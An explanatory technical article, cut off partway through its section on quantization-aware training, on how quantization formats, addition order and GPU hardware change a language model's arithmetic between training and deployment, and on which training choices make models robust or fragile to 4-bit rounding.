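# Training AI models to tolerate quantization and hardware-dependent arithmetic

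## What changes in a model's arithmetic between training and deployment?

The machines that serve a large language model to users often do its arithmetic less precisely than the machines that trained it, or at least differently. Training sets the model's *weights*, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds to text. Serving software splits a user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers that each layer produces for that text are the *activations*. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its *logit*, and the software uses these scores to pick the next token, either by taking the highest (greedy decoding) or by a weighted random draw. The software keeps some activations, the keys and values, in a *key-value (KV) cache* so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new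 token. This cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each output is a sum of thousands of products. Deployment can change both the numbers in those sums and how the machine adds them.

### Number formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. Its exponent bits set its magnitude, and its fraction bits (the mantissa) set its precision, which is how finely it can distinguish neighbouring values. BF16, the usual format for large models, and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 gives more of them to the exponent, so it has a wider range but less precision. The precisions and ranges below come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025). A name such as E4M3 means four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

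| Format | Stored fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 0.125 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the number 1.00012 to illustrate the effect of gaps between representable numbers. FP32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to 1.

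### Rounding to a 4-bit grid

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, on a coarser grid of values. Its main purpose is to reduce memory traffic. The chip has to read the weights again to generate each token, so time and energy rise with the number of bytes, as Jokar explains in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026). W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, which reduces the amount of data read. W4A4 uses 4 bits for both and also lets the chip use its faster low-precision multipliers, which helps most with long prompts and busy servers. The KV cache can have its own bit width.

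Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model without training its weights further, usually using a small sample of text. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the deployed format's rounding in the forward pass during training, so the weights can adapt to it. According to *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), QAT often recovers accuracy that PTQ loses, especially at 4 bits and below.

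Both approaches need a quantizer, the full rule that turns a number into its low-bit version. The plainest is the symmetric uniform quantizer:

$$\hat{x} = s \cdot \mathrm{clamp}(\mathrm{round}(x/s),\ q_{\min},\ q_{\max})$$

Here $s$ is the step size, or scale, which is the distance between neighbouring grid values. Dividing by $s$ and rounding gives an integer code, the clamp sets any code outside the available range to the nearest limit, and multiplying by $s$ approximately recovers the original number. Memory holds only the codes and one copy of $s$ for each group of numbers that share it.

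A signed 4-bit integer ranges from −8 to 7. If the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.90 are divided by a scale $s$ chosen so that the largest becomes 7, then $s$ = 0.90/7 ≈ 0.129. Dividing 0.31 by $s$ gives 2.41, which rounds to the code 2, and multiplying 2 by $s$ gives a restored weight of 0.257. If a fifth weight, 3.5, shares the same scale, $s$ rises to 3.5/7 = 0.5.

| Weight | Code at s ≈ 0.129 | Restored | Code at s = 0.5 | Restored |
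|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2 | 0.257 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.129 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.129 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.900 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | | | 7 | 3.5 |

Two of the small weights have become zero, and 0.31 has grown by more than half. The summed squared error on the original four weights rises roughly tenfold, from 0.0063 to 0.065, while the outlier is represented exactly. One could instead keep $s$ small and let the clamp reduce the outlier. Engineers do this only sparingly, because extreme activations carry information the model needs. Jokar cites work by Dettmers and colleagues in which zeroing the outlier features hurt a model far more than zeroing the same number of random features.

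How much an outlier costs depends on what Jokar calls the crest factor, the largest magnitude in a group divided by the group's root-mean-square. If rounding errors spread evenly across a step, their mean square is $s^2/12$. At 4 bits, with $s$ equal to the largest magnitude over 7, error power relative to signal power is then the crest factor squared, divided by 588. Jokar's example group of sixteen weights with one outlier has a crest factor of 3.7, which puts the error at about 2.3% of the signal. The same outlier among 128 weights gives a crest factor of about 6.6 and an error of 7.4%. At 8 bits the divisor is about 194,000, so even bad outliers do little damage there. (The even-spread assumption gets rough once much of a group rounds to zero, as in the table.)

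Real activations are worse than these examples. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and Hu, 2025) reports that outliers in some layers exceed most other activations by a factor of more than 100. The obvious remedy is to let fewer numbers share a scale. Instead of one scale for the whole weight matrix, there can be one for each channel (a row or column of the matrix) or one for each small group within a channel. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, at W4A4 with simple round-to-nearest, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The BF16 model had a perplexity of 9.76. The INT4 version had a perplexity of 257 with one scale per channel, which made it unusable, and 11.75 with one scale per 16 values.

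Scales take up memory too. The storage per element is the element's bits plus the scale's bits divided by the group size. Liu and colleagues used 32-bit scales, so their 4-bit elements, in groups of 16, took 6 bits each. Two newer formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, use smaller scales. Both store each element as FP4, whose possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, closer together near zero, where most weights lie. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 elements an 8-bit scale that can only be a power of two. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 an 8-bit scale with three fraction bits, and adds one scale for the whole tensor (the full array of numbers). The storage formula in *MXCode* (2026) gives 4.25 bits per element for MXFP4 and 4.5 for NVFP4.

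Restricting MXFP4 scales to powers of two causes substantial error. If the four weights from above are in an MXFP4 block whose largest value is 0.90, the standard rule gives a scale of 0.125. Dividing 0.90 by 0.125 gives 7.2, which the quantizer clips to the grid's maximum of 6, restoring 0.75. An NVFP4 block (leaving the tensor-wide scale aside) can use a scale of about 0.156 and restores 0.94. INT4 restored 0.90. The measurements of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. On the same small model, MXFP4 scored 15.17 and NVFP4 scored 11.54, where lower is better. Changing only the MXFP4 scale to the NVFP4 type lowered the score from 15.17 to 12.04, while halving only the block size lowered it to 14.52. Most of the gap therefore comes from the scale's format, at least for a one-billion-parameter model with no other corrections.

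The term "4-bit model" doesn't fully specify a model's arithmetic. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, notes that an MXFP4 and an NVFP4 copy of a tensor can have the same bits for every element and still decode to different values. The MX standard is also still changing, with version 1.1.0 released in October 2026. In addition, not all of a model's numbers are stored in 4 bits. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b uses MXFP4 for its expert layers (sub-networks of which only a few run for each token) but not for attention, the embeddings or the output layer, according to Jokar. Moonshot AI used QAT to produce Kimi K2 Thinking, which has INT4 weights, in groups of 32, for its experts and keeps the same other parts in BF16.

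### Why the order of addition matters

A model that runs in its training format can still give different results on different machines, because floating-point addition rounds after every step and the result depends on how the machine groups the sum. Between 256 and 512, for example, BF16 can represent only even integers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between two representable values, and the standard tie rule rounds it to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

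Matrix-multiplication kernels (a kernel is the routine that carries out one operation on a chip) reduce the problem by keeping running totals in FP32. But FP32 has the same limit at 16,777,216 that BF16 has at 256. A tiny difference in an FP32 total can also change which of two neighbouring BF16 values it finally rounds to. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

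Long sums occur throughout a model, and *LLM-42* (2026) lists them in matrix multiplication, attention, normalization and the communication between chips. Batch size is the better-supported explanation for most of the variation in their order. Yuan and colleagues instead attributed it to thread scheduling, because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads at once and whichever finishes first adds its part first. Thinking Machines dispute this for ordinary inference. They repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, and they point out that a model's forward pass normally contains no operation that adds results in order of arrival. Some kernels still use such operations, but *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of automatically written kernels, also calls them uncommon in modern inference.

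Servers process many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute entire sums by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and then combines the subtotals (a "split-K" kernel). The sequence of additions for the same request therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling. In the Thinking Machines demonstration, multiplying one row alone and multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 gave results that differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual products reached a million. Kernels that avoid this have *batch invariance*, meaning that a request's result does not depend on which other requests share its batch.

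Batch invariance does not help when the number of GPUs changes. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which spreads each layer over several GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces where this changes the order of addition. The order stays the same in layers where each GPU computes complete outputs, but changes in layers where each GPU holds only a slice of every sum. For example, one GPU would add eight products from first to last, while two GPUs would each add four and then combine the subtotals.

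Kernel choice adds more variation. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication and select one based on the matrix shape and chip, sometimes after running a quick speed test. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same speed test on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The test selected the same configuration on all three chips for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single chip changed the selected configuration for one of the nine shapes, because the candidates were almost equally fast.

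Chip generation affects arithmetic even below the level of the kernel. Modern GPUs multiply matrices in dedicated circuits that do not follow IEEE 754, the standard for rounding floating-point results. Using specially built test inputs, Khattak and Mikaitis determined that for FP16 inputs NVIDIA's V100 adds four products at a time before rounding and the A100 adds eight. According to the reconstruction in *Hawkeye* (2026), the circuits in NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, also cut off low-order digits when aligning numbers for addition. AMD's MI100 adds small groups of products exactly and rounds once at the end. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) concludes that software settings cannot make such circuits agree across devices. Software can only avoid them by using the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the standard but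 are slower.

### Three kinds of numerical change

Deliberate quantization is the largest change for most models and also the easiest to foresee. Rounding to INT4 can move a weight by up to half a step, about 7% of the largest value in its group, and it changes nearly every weight in the quantized layers. But the rounding rule is known, and the rounded weights stay the same for every request, so anyone who knows the format in advance can test the rounded model before release or simulate the rounding during training. Activation rounding is a little harder to foresee because it varies with the input, although its rule is also fixed.

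Incidental rounding differences are much smaller and less predictable than the changes made by quantization. Storing a number in BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%. When Cooper and colleagues ran identical FP32 multiplications on three chips, the largest discrepancies were between 0.3 and 5 millionths of the output's scale. The direction of a given discrepancy can't be predicted, because it depends on server load and on which chip handles the request. These discrepancies usually don't affect the text, but they matter when the *logit gap*, the difference between the scores of the two highest-ranked tokens, is very small. Yuan and colleagues show a BF16 model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Under greedy decoding, this change in ranking causes a *token flip*, and the rest of the answer can change too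 because every later token depends on the earlier ones. On one small set of competition mathematics problems, such flips made a model's accuracy vary by up to 9% between hardware set-ups.

Errors built into special hardware vary the most in size. Those in GPU matrix circuits are about as small as ordinary rounding errors. Some low-power chips keep running totals in narrow registers that can overflow, and Song and colleagues warn that this can happen even when a simulation of the quantized model looked accurate. Other designs save energy by multiplying inexactly, for instance with analogue currents. Digital circuits repeat their errors exactly, which makes them predictable. Khattak and colleagues built software models of three generations of AMD hardware that matched it bit for bit on 10 million sets of random inputs, although they had to work out the behaviour by experiment because AMD does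 not document it. Analogue circuits vary from device to device and drift over time, so a developer can at best know the statistics of their errors.

Developers measure a model's accuracy, reliability and safety using certain weights in a certain numerical format, run by certain software on certain chips, but users may get a different combination. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking that a provider runs the model it advertises, observes that real deployments mix inference software, custom kernels and GPU types. If a laboratory measures how often its BF16 model refuses dangerous requests and a provider then serves a 4-bit copy, the measurement is evidence about the copy only to the extent that the refusals survived the rounding. Similar average accuracy is weak evidence that they did, because a model can keep its score while changing its answers to particular inputs. The problem is greatest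 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and quantize after the developer's tests have ended.

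## Why do trained models tolerate rounding, and which training choices make them fragile?

A model tolerates rounding if small changes to its weights barely raise its *loss*, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) The increase depends on how large the rounding errors are and how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, both of which training affects.

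### The second-order estimate

Let $w$ be the list of all trained weights and $d$ the list of their rounding errors, so that the quantized model has weights $w + d$. For small errors, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w+d) \approx L(w) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the loss, and $H$ is the curvature matrix, or Hessian. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. Near a minimum the slope is close to zero, so the loss rises by about half of $d^\top H d$, which is

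$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\, d_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} H_{ij}\, d_i d_j$$

If the weights lie at random places between grid values, their errors spread evenly across a step $s$, so they average zero and have the mean square of $s^2/12$ used earlier. If the errors are also independent of each other, the products $d_i d_j$ average to zero and only the first sum remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \frac{s^2}{24}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

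The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step, which quadruples the expected rise. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step about 17 times as large (255 intervals become 15) and the expected rise about 289 times as large. Training can therefore make a model fragile by increasing the curvature or by producing outliers that enlarge the step.

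The formula gives an average over many possible error patterns, but a particular pattern can raise the loss much more. *HeRo-Q* (2026), which proposes a curvature-based quantization method, stresses that a small rounding error can raise the loss sharply if it points in a high-curvature direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. An error of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second.

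The estimate also fails when errors are correlated. Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of a thousand weights. Independent errors mostly cancel in that sum. If every weight moves up by the same amount, the errors add, and the loss rises a thousand times as much as it would with independent errors of that size. Quantization methods can also use correlation to make errors cancel. GPTQ, a widely used PTQ method, rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error made so far.

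The loss surface resembles a parabola only close to the trained weights, so the formula is less reliable when rounding steps are large. At 4 bits, the higher-order terms can matter, and the errors no longer spread evenly if many weights round to zero. The formula also covers only weights, because no single $d$ can describe the rounding of activations.

### How errors cancel inside a network

The estimate does not explain why a trained network's loss is flat enough to survive 4-bit rounding. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* by following the errors from layer to layer. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, to NVFP4 without calibration, and left the activations and the output layer in BF16. Average accuracy over six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points. Most of that came from WinoGrande,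 a test of resolving pronouns, where accuracy fell from 72.85% to 70.48%. The other five scores fell by an average of 0.04 points. Individual predictions changed more than these averages suggest, with token flips at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text.

Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of a trained network and of a randomly initialised copy. The rounded weights were equally close to the originals in both networks, with a cosine similarity of about 0.996. They then compared the error in the final *hidden state*, the vector that the network carries from layer to layer and to which each layer adds an update. This error was 5.5 times as large in the random copy, so the trained model's low error must come from something the network acquires in training, not simply from the closeness of the rounded weights to the originals.

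Chen and colleagues found that the error a layer adds tends to point against the error it inherits. If $\Delta h$ is the inherited error and $\Delta u$ is the error in the layer's update, the squared length of the total is

$$\|\Delta h + \Delta u\|^2 = \|\Delta h\|^2 + \|\Delta u\|^2 + 2\langle \Delta h, \Delta u \rangle$$

If a layer inherits an error of length 3 and adds a perpendicular error of length 2, the total error has length √13, or about 3.6. If the new error points partly backwards, at 120 degrees to the inherited one, twice their dot product is −6. The squared length of the total is then 9 + 4 − 6 = 7, so its length is about 2.6, which is less than the layer inherited. Over the first 48 layers of the trained Qwen3-32B, this dot-product term cancelled 50.2% of the squared error that the layers added. In the random network, it was never more than 0.16% of the added squared error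 in any layer.

An experiment tested whether the cancellation matters by removing it in layers 17 to 48, where it is strongest. Making each new error perpendicular to the inherited one, while keeping its length, increased the relative error at the final layer to 2.94 times its original value. Reversing the new errors instead increased it to 8.41 times its original value. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with a random network, which differs from a trained one in many other ways.

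Almost all of the cancellation comes from how a layer's output changes when its input is slightly wrong, and less than 0.1% comes directly from rounding that layer's own weights. This would explain why Chen and colleagues saw similar cancellation when they rounded activations instead of weights, and when they used GPTQ instead of plain rounding. They don't know why training produces this cancellation, though they suggest the randomness of training updates may play a part. Their averages leave out about 0.28% of positions, where the cancellation failed and the quantized hidden state moved far from the original. Because they studied one predicted token at a time, the results don't show how errors build up over a long answer.

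The output layer reduces the effect of the remaining error. It stores one vector per vocabulary token and computes each logit as the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. In Qwen3-32B, quantization rotated this state by about 12.5 degrees on average and changed its length by only 3.7%. The angle between the state and a given token's vector changed by only 0.16 degrees on average, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a rotation in a random direction has almost no component towards any one fixed vector. If the direction is random, the expected change in angle is the rotation multiplied by about $\sqrt{2/(\pi(D-1))}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. For Qwen3-32B, this predicts a change of about 1/90 of the rotation, close to the measured 1/79.

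High-ranked tokens benefit most. For a rotation $\alpha$ and a token vector at angle $\theta$ to the hidden state, the expected relative change in the logit is roughly

$$\alpha \,|\tan\theta|\, \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (D-1)}}$$

With the values for Qwen3-32B, this gives a logit change of about 1.4% for a token at 80 degrees and 7% for one at 88 degrees. Higher-ranked tokens tend to have smaller angles, so their logits change proportionally less. But even a 1% change can flip the token when the logit gap is narrow.

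### Does longer training make a model harder to quantize?

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that two 2024 studies of scaling laws for post-training quantization mostly measured the effect of the learning rate. Those studies, by Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al., proposed that quantization does more damage to models trained on more data. If data volume were itself the cause, quantization would become steadily less useful, because developers increasingly train small models on very large datasets.

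The *learning rate* controls how far each training update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which lets the model reach a lower loss. In a cosine schedule, it falls along a smooth curve over the whole run, so changing the number of training tokens also changes the schedule. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end, so researchers can separate the effect of more data from the effect of a falling learning rate.

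Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize hundreds of intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from six open projects to 3 and 4 bits. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantization error, measured as the relative rise in loss, grew quickly at the very start, stayed roughly level, and then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. For the OLMo 2 models, which have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the learning rate followed a slow cosine decay over 4 to 6 trillion tokens and then a short, steep linear decay. Their quantization error rose gradually in the first phase and sharply in the second.

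These trajectories alone don't establish the cause, because the OLMo 2 developers also changed the training data for the final phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a 160-million-parameter model on a single dataset for up to 100 billion tokens. They branched from the constant phase at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate in each branch. All the branches ended with similar quantization error, even though the longest run used about eight times as much data as the shortest. When the researchers repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original cosine schedule, the damage from quantization again grew with the amount of data. With warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter one.

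The earlier observation therefore still holds for the cosine schedule, but it does not show that more data must make a model fragile. More data may still have some effect, because the error also rose slightly while the learning rate was constant, and the smallest model became more fragile under both schedules. The controlled runs are also tiny by current standards. For models with billions of parameters, the evidence that learning-rate decay matters more than data comes mainly from training runs that the researchers did not control.

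Curvature may explain why quantization error rises when the learning rate decays. In the 160-million-parameter runs, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, followed much the same pattern as the error, staying steady while the learning rate was constant and rising abruptly when the rate fell. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also compared runs with different peak learning rates. At lower rates, rounding moved the weights less but raised the loss more, because the surrounding loss surface was steeper. This fits the second-order estimate, in which a large enough increase in curvature can outweigh a smaller change in the weights.

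*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) disputes parts of this account. Armstrong applied simple INT4 rounding, with one scale per 128 weights, to all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a small model trained with a cosine schedule. Full-precision perplexity was lowest at step 77,000 of 143,000. The gap between INT4 and full-precision perplexity began to grow rapidly soon afterwards, when the learning rate was still about 45% of its maximum. Armstrong concludes that the damage comes more from continued updates after the model has stopped improving than from learning-rate decay itself.

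The INT8 gap stayed below 1% throughout. Armstrong takes this as a sign that the problem is specific to the 16 levels of the INT4 grid, but the second-order estimate predicts nearly the same result. The last column below shows the expected INT8 gap, calculated by converting each INT4 gap into a rise in loss and dividing it by 289.

| Training step | Learning rate (% of maximum) | Full-precision perplexity | INT4 gap | INT8 gap | INT8 gap expected from INT4 |
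|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.2 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 70,000 | 57.2 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| 120,000 | 15.7 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% | 0.33% |
| 143,000 | 10.0 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% | 0.63% |

The measured INT8 gaps are somewhat larger than expected, which makes sense because the INT8 test used one scale for a whole channel, making its grid relatively coarse. The INT8 gap also grew about sevenfold after step 70,000, so the model apparently became more sensitive to rounding in general, though only the 4-bit grid was coarse enough to make this obvious.

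Armstrong also argues against the curvature explanation, on the grounds that a model can have almost no curvature in its steepest direction and still collapse at INT4. But the estimate depends on the trace, and millions of slightly curved directions can contribute to that. The timing doesn't rule out learning-rate decay either, since the rate had been falling for most of the run and kept falling as the gap grew.

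Another experiment by Armstrong fits less well with the idea that high learning rates protect a model. Armstrong trained copies of the step-70,000 checkpoint for another 30,000 steps. Copies that continued the cosine schedule ended with an average INT4 gap of 12.3%, while those whose learning rate repeatedly jumped back to its maximum ended with 16.7%. But these runs used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million, and their full-precision perplexity worsened to about 44, so they may be weak evidence about normal training.

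Skipping the decay would keep the model easier to quantize but reduce its full-precision quality. *Weight averaging* may avoid this tradeoff. It takes the mean of the weights from several checkpoints, which smooths out the noise of individual updates much as a lower learning rate does. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained their 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for 100 billion tokens and averaged recent checkpoints along the way. In full precision, the averaged model was worse than versions with a decayed learning rate, but after 3-bit quantization it had a lower loss than all of them. Averaging models from separate runs also helped. The OLMo 2 developers merged several models trained on different final data mixtures, and the merged model degraded less under quantization than any of the original models.

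Some training choices make models more tolerant of rounding without seeming to hurt them at full precision. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 at similar validation loss, the higher rate gave better low-bit results. Stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero at each update, also reduced quantization error among models of similar quality, though its effect was smaller than the learning rate's. Among SmolLM3's later training stages, extending the model's context length reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, training on reasoning increased it sharply, and the fine-tuning and preference training that followed reduced it again.

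### Preventing outliers during pretraining

Outliers affect the step size, the other part of the estimate. However, outlying weights do not explain the collapse of Pythia-160m. Armstrong measured *excess kurtosis*, which is zero for a bell curve and grows when a few values are far larger than the rest. In the model's weights, it peaked at about 28 near step 87,000, then fell to 3.3 while the INT4 gap grew rapidly. Activations have larger outliers, which matter most at W4A4.

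One suspected cause is Adam, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. This treats channels individually, and a few of them can accumulate very large values. Normalization layers can add to the problem by multiplying each channel by its own learned factor. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the update for a weight matrix as a whole. It replaces the update $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the update's strengths in different directions, with approximately $UV^\top$. This gives all directions roughly equal strength and doesn't treat any channel individually.

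Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with two changes to the architecture. They gave each normalization layer a single scale for all channels, and they added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread out any outliers that arise there. In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, replacing Adam with Muon everywhere except the embeddings only reduced excess kurtosis in the activations from 1,819 to 1,575, while the full recipe reduced it to 0.04.

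The full recipe also greatly reduced the damage from simple rounding of weights, activations and KV cache to 4 bits. Perplexity rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the recipe, and from 11.4 to about 80,000 with Adam. Park and colleagues then trained both versions on a trillion tokens. At 4 bits, the outlier-free model averaged 35.7 over ten benchmarks. The Adam model averaged 26.5, and many of its scores were close to chance. The recipe added about 2% to training time.

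Better PTQ removes most of the advantage that preventing outliers has under simple rounding. Rotation methods multiply the activations by a matrix that spreads each outlier over many channels, and apply the reverse rotation to the weights so the product stays the same. With SpinQuant, which learns the rotations, the trillion-token Adam model had a 4-bit perplexity of 14.94, and the outlier-free model had 13.66.

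Attention is another source of large activations. An attention head computes a weighted average over earlier tokens, and its weights must add up to one. A head with nothing useful to contribute must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Extreme activations often accompany these sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each head a gate, a set of multipliers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's hidden state. The gate lets a head contribute almost nothing without using a sink.

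In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity also improved slightly, from 6.03 to 5.76. The gate has to depend on the input, since a version with fixed multipliers left the average largest activation at 471. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise reports that input-dependent gates remove sinks and fixed ones do not. However, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that gates use additional memory during pretraining.

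The large activations are the problem for quantization, and they can be removed without removing the sinks. When Qiu and colleagues placed the gate earlier, on the values that attention averages, the average largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of attention. Park and colleagues' outlier-free models also kept their sinks. A more direct approach is to penalise large activations in the training loss. *TWEO* reports that this penalty reduced the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20, which allowed 8-bit quantization of weights and activations with a single scale per tensor.

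However, fewer outliers do not guarantee a more robust model. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with different optimizers, stopped each at the same loss, and rounded weights and activations to 4 bits with one scale per row. Muon's models had the smallest outliers, but at the largest size their average accuracy on three benchmarks was only 47.8%, compared with 62.5% for AdamW (a common version of Adam). Shampoo, an optimizer that uses curvature information, produced the largest outliers but averaged 63.9%.

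Their explanation is that outliers predict the error that rounding adds in one layer, while most of the final error comes from earlier layers and grows as it passes through the network. Models trained with Muon amplified errors from earlier layers the most in their linear layers. Chen and colleagues also traced a model's robustness to how it passes on errors.

Vlassis and colleagues tested Muon without the other two parts of the outlier-safe recipe, so its poor result does not directly contradict Park and colleagues. It does conflict with the idea that Muon alone makes models robust, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), which used Muon while training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, found that Muon-trained models lost less than Adam-trained ones under GPTQ on six of eight benchmarks. The weight distributions did not differ, so they could not explain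 the result. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues recommend measuring quantization error while choosing training settings, before a large run begins. This is safer than relying on an outlier count, which in the comparison by Vlassis and colleagues would have favoured the optimizer that did worst at the largest size.

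## How does quantization-aware training work?

The methods in the previous section make a model more tolerant of rounding in general. QAT prepares it for one particular format, because the training loss measures how well the rounded model performs. Developers usually start with a trained high-precision model and train it a little further, although some train a low-bit model from scratch.

### One training step

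For each weight, the training software keeps a high-precision number called the *latent weight*. A training step then has four parts:

1. The quantizer converts each latent weight to a low-bit code and immediately back to an ordinary floating-point number. This is *fake quantization*: the number now has the value it would have after 4-bit storage, but it still takes up 16 or 32 bits.
2. The model processes a batch of text with these rounded weights, and the software computes the loss.
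3. The backward pass computes the gradient of the loss for each rounded weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased.
4. The optimizer applies this gradient to the latent weight. The next step rounds the result anew.

Latent weights are necessary because a single update is usually much smaller than the step size. On a grid with a step of 0.2, rounding would erase each update of 0.05 to a rounded weight, so the weight would never change. A latent weight accumulates these small updates until it rounds to a different grid value.

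After the last step, the software rounds the latent weights one final time, saves the codes and scales, and deletes the latent weights. If $\bar w_i$ and $\bar x_i$ are the integer codes of the weights and activations in a sum, and $s_w$ and $s_x$ are their scales, then

$$\sum_i (s_w \bar w_i)(s_x \bar x_i) = s_w s_x \sum_i \bar w_i \bar x_i$$

Training computes the left side in floating point. The deployed chip can add up the integer products on the right and rescale the total once. *Learned Step Size Quantization* (Esser, McKinstry and colleagues, 2019) describes this method. The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, so they differ only by ordinary rounding errors, provided the chip's running total does not overflow. The equality also requires the same quantizer in training and export. If a model trains with one scale per 32 weights and someone exports it with one scale per 128, it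 will have errors that were not present in training.

QAT reduces the resources needed to run the deployed model, but not those needed to train it. Song and colleagues list the high-precision weights and the optimizer's stored data among the main sources of training overhead.

### A gradient for rounding

On a grid with a step of 0.2, a latent weight of 0.31 is 1.55 steps, which rounds to the code 2, so the model uses 0.4. If the latent weight rises to 0.32, the model still uses 0.4 and the loss stays the same, so the true gradient for the latent weight is zero. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between codes, such as 0.3 and 0.5, where the rounded value jumps and the gradient is undefined. Ordinary training would therefore leave every latent weight where it started.

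The usual solution is the *straight-through estimator*, which rounds in the forward pass but treats rounding as if it did nothing in the backward pass. By the chain rule, the gradient for the latent weight $w$ is the gradient for the rounded weight $\hat w$ times the slope of the rounding function. The estimator replaces that slope, which is really zero, with 1 inside the grid's range and 0 outside it:

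$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial \hat w} & \text{if } q_{\min} \le w/s \le q_{\max} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

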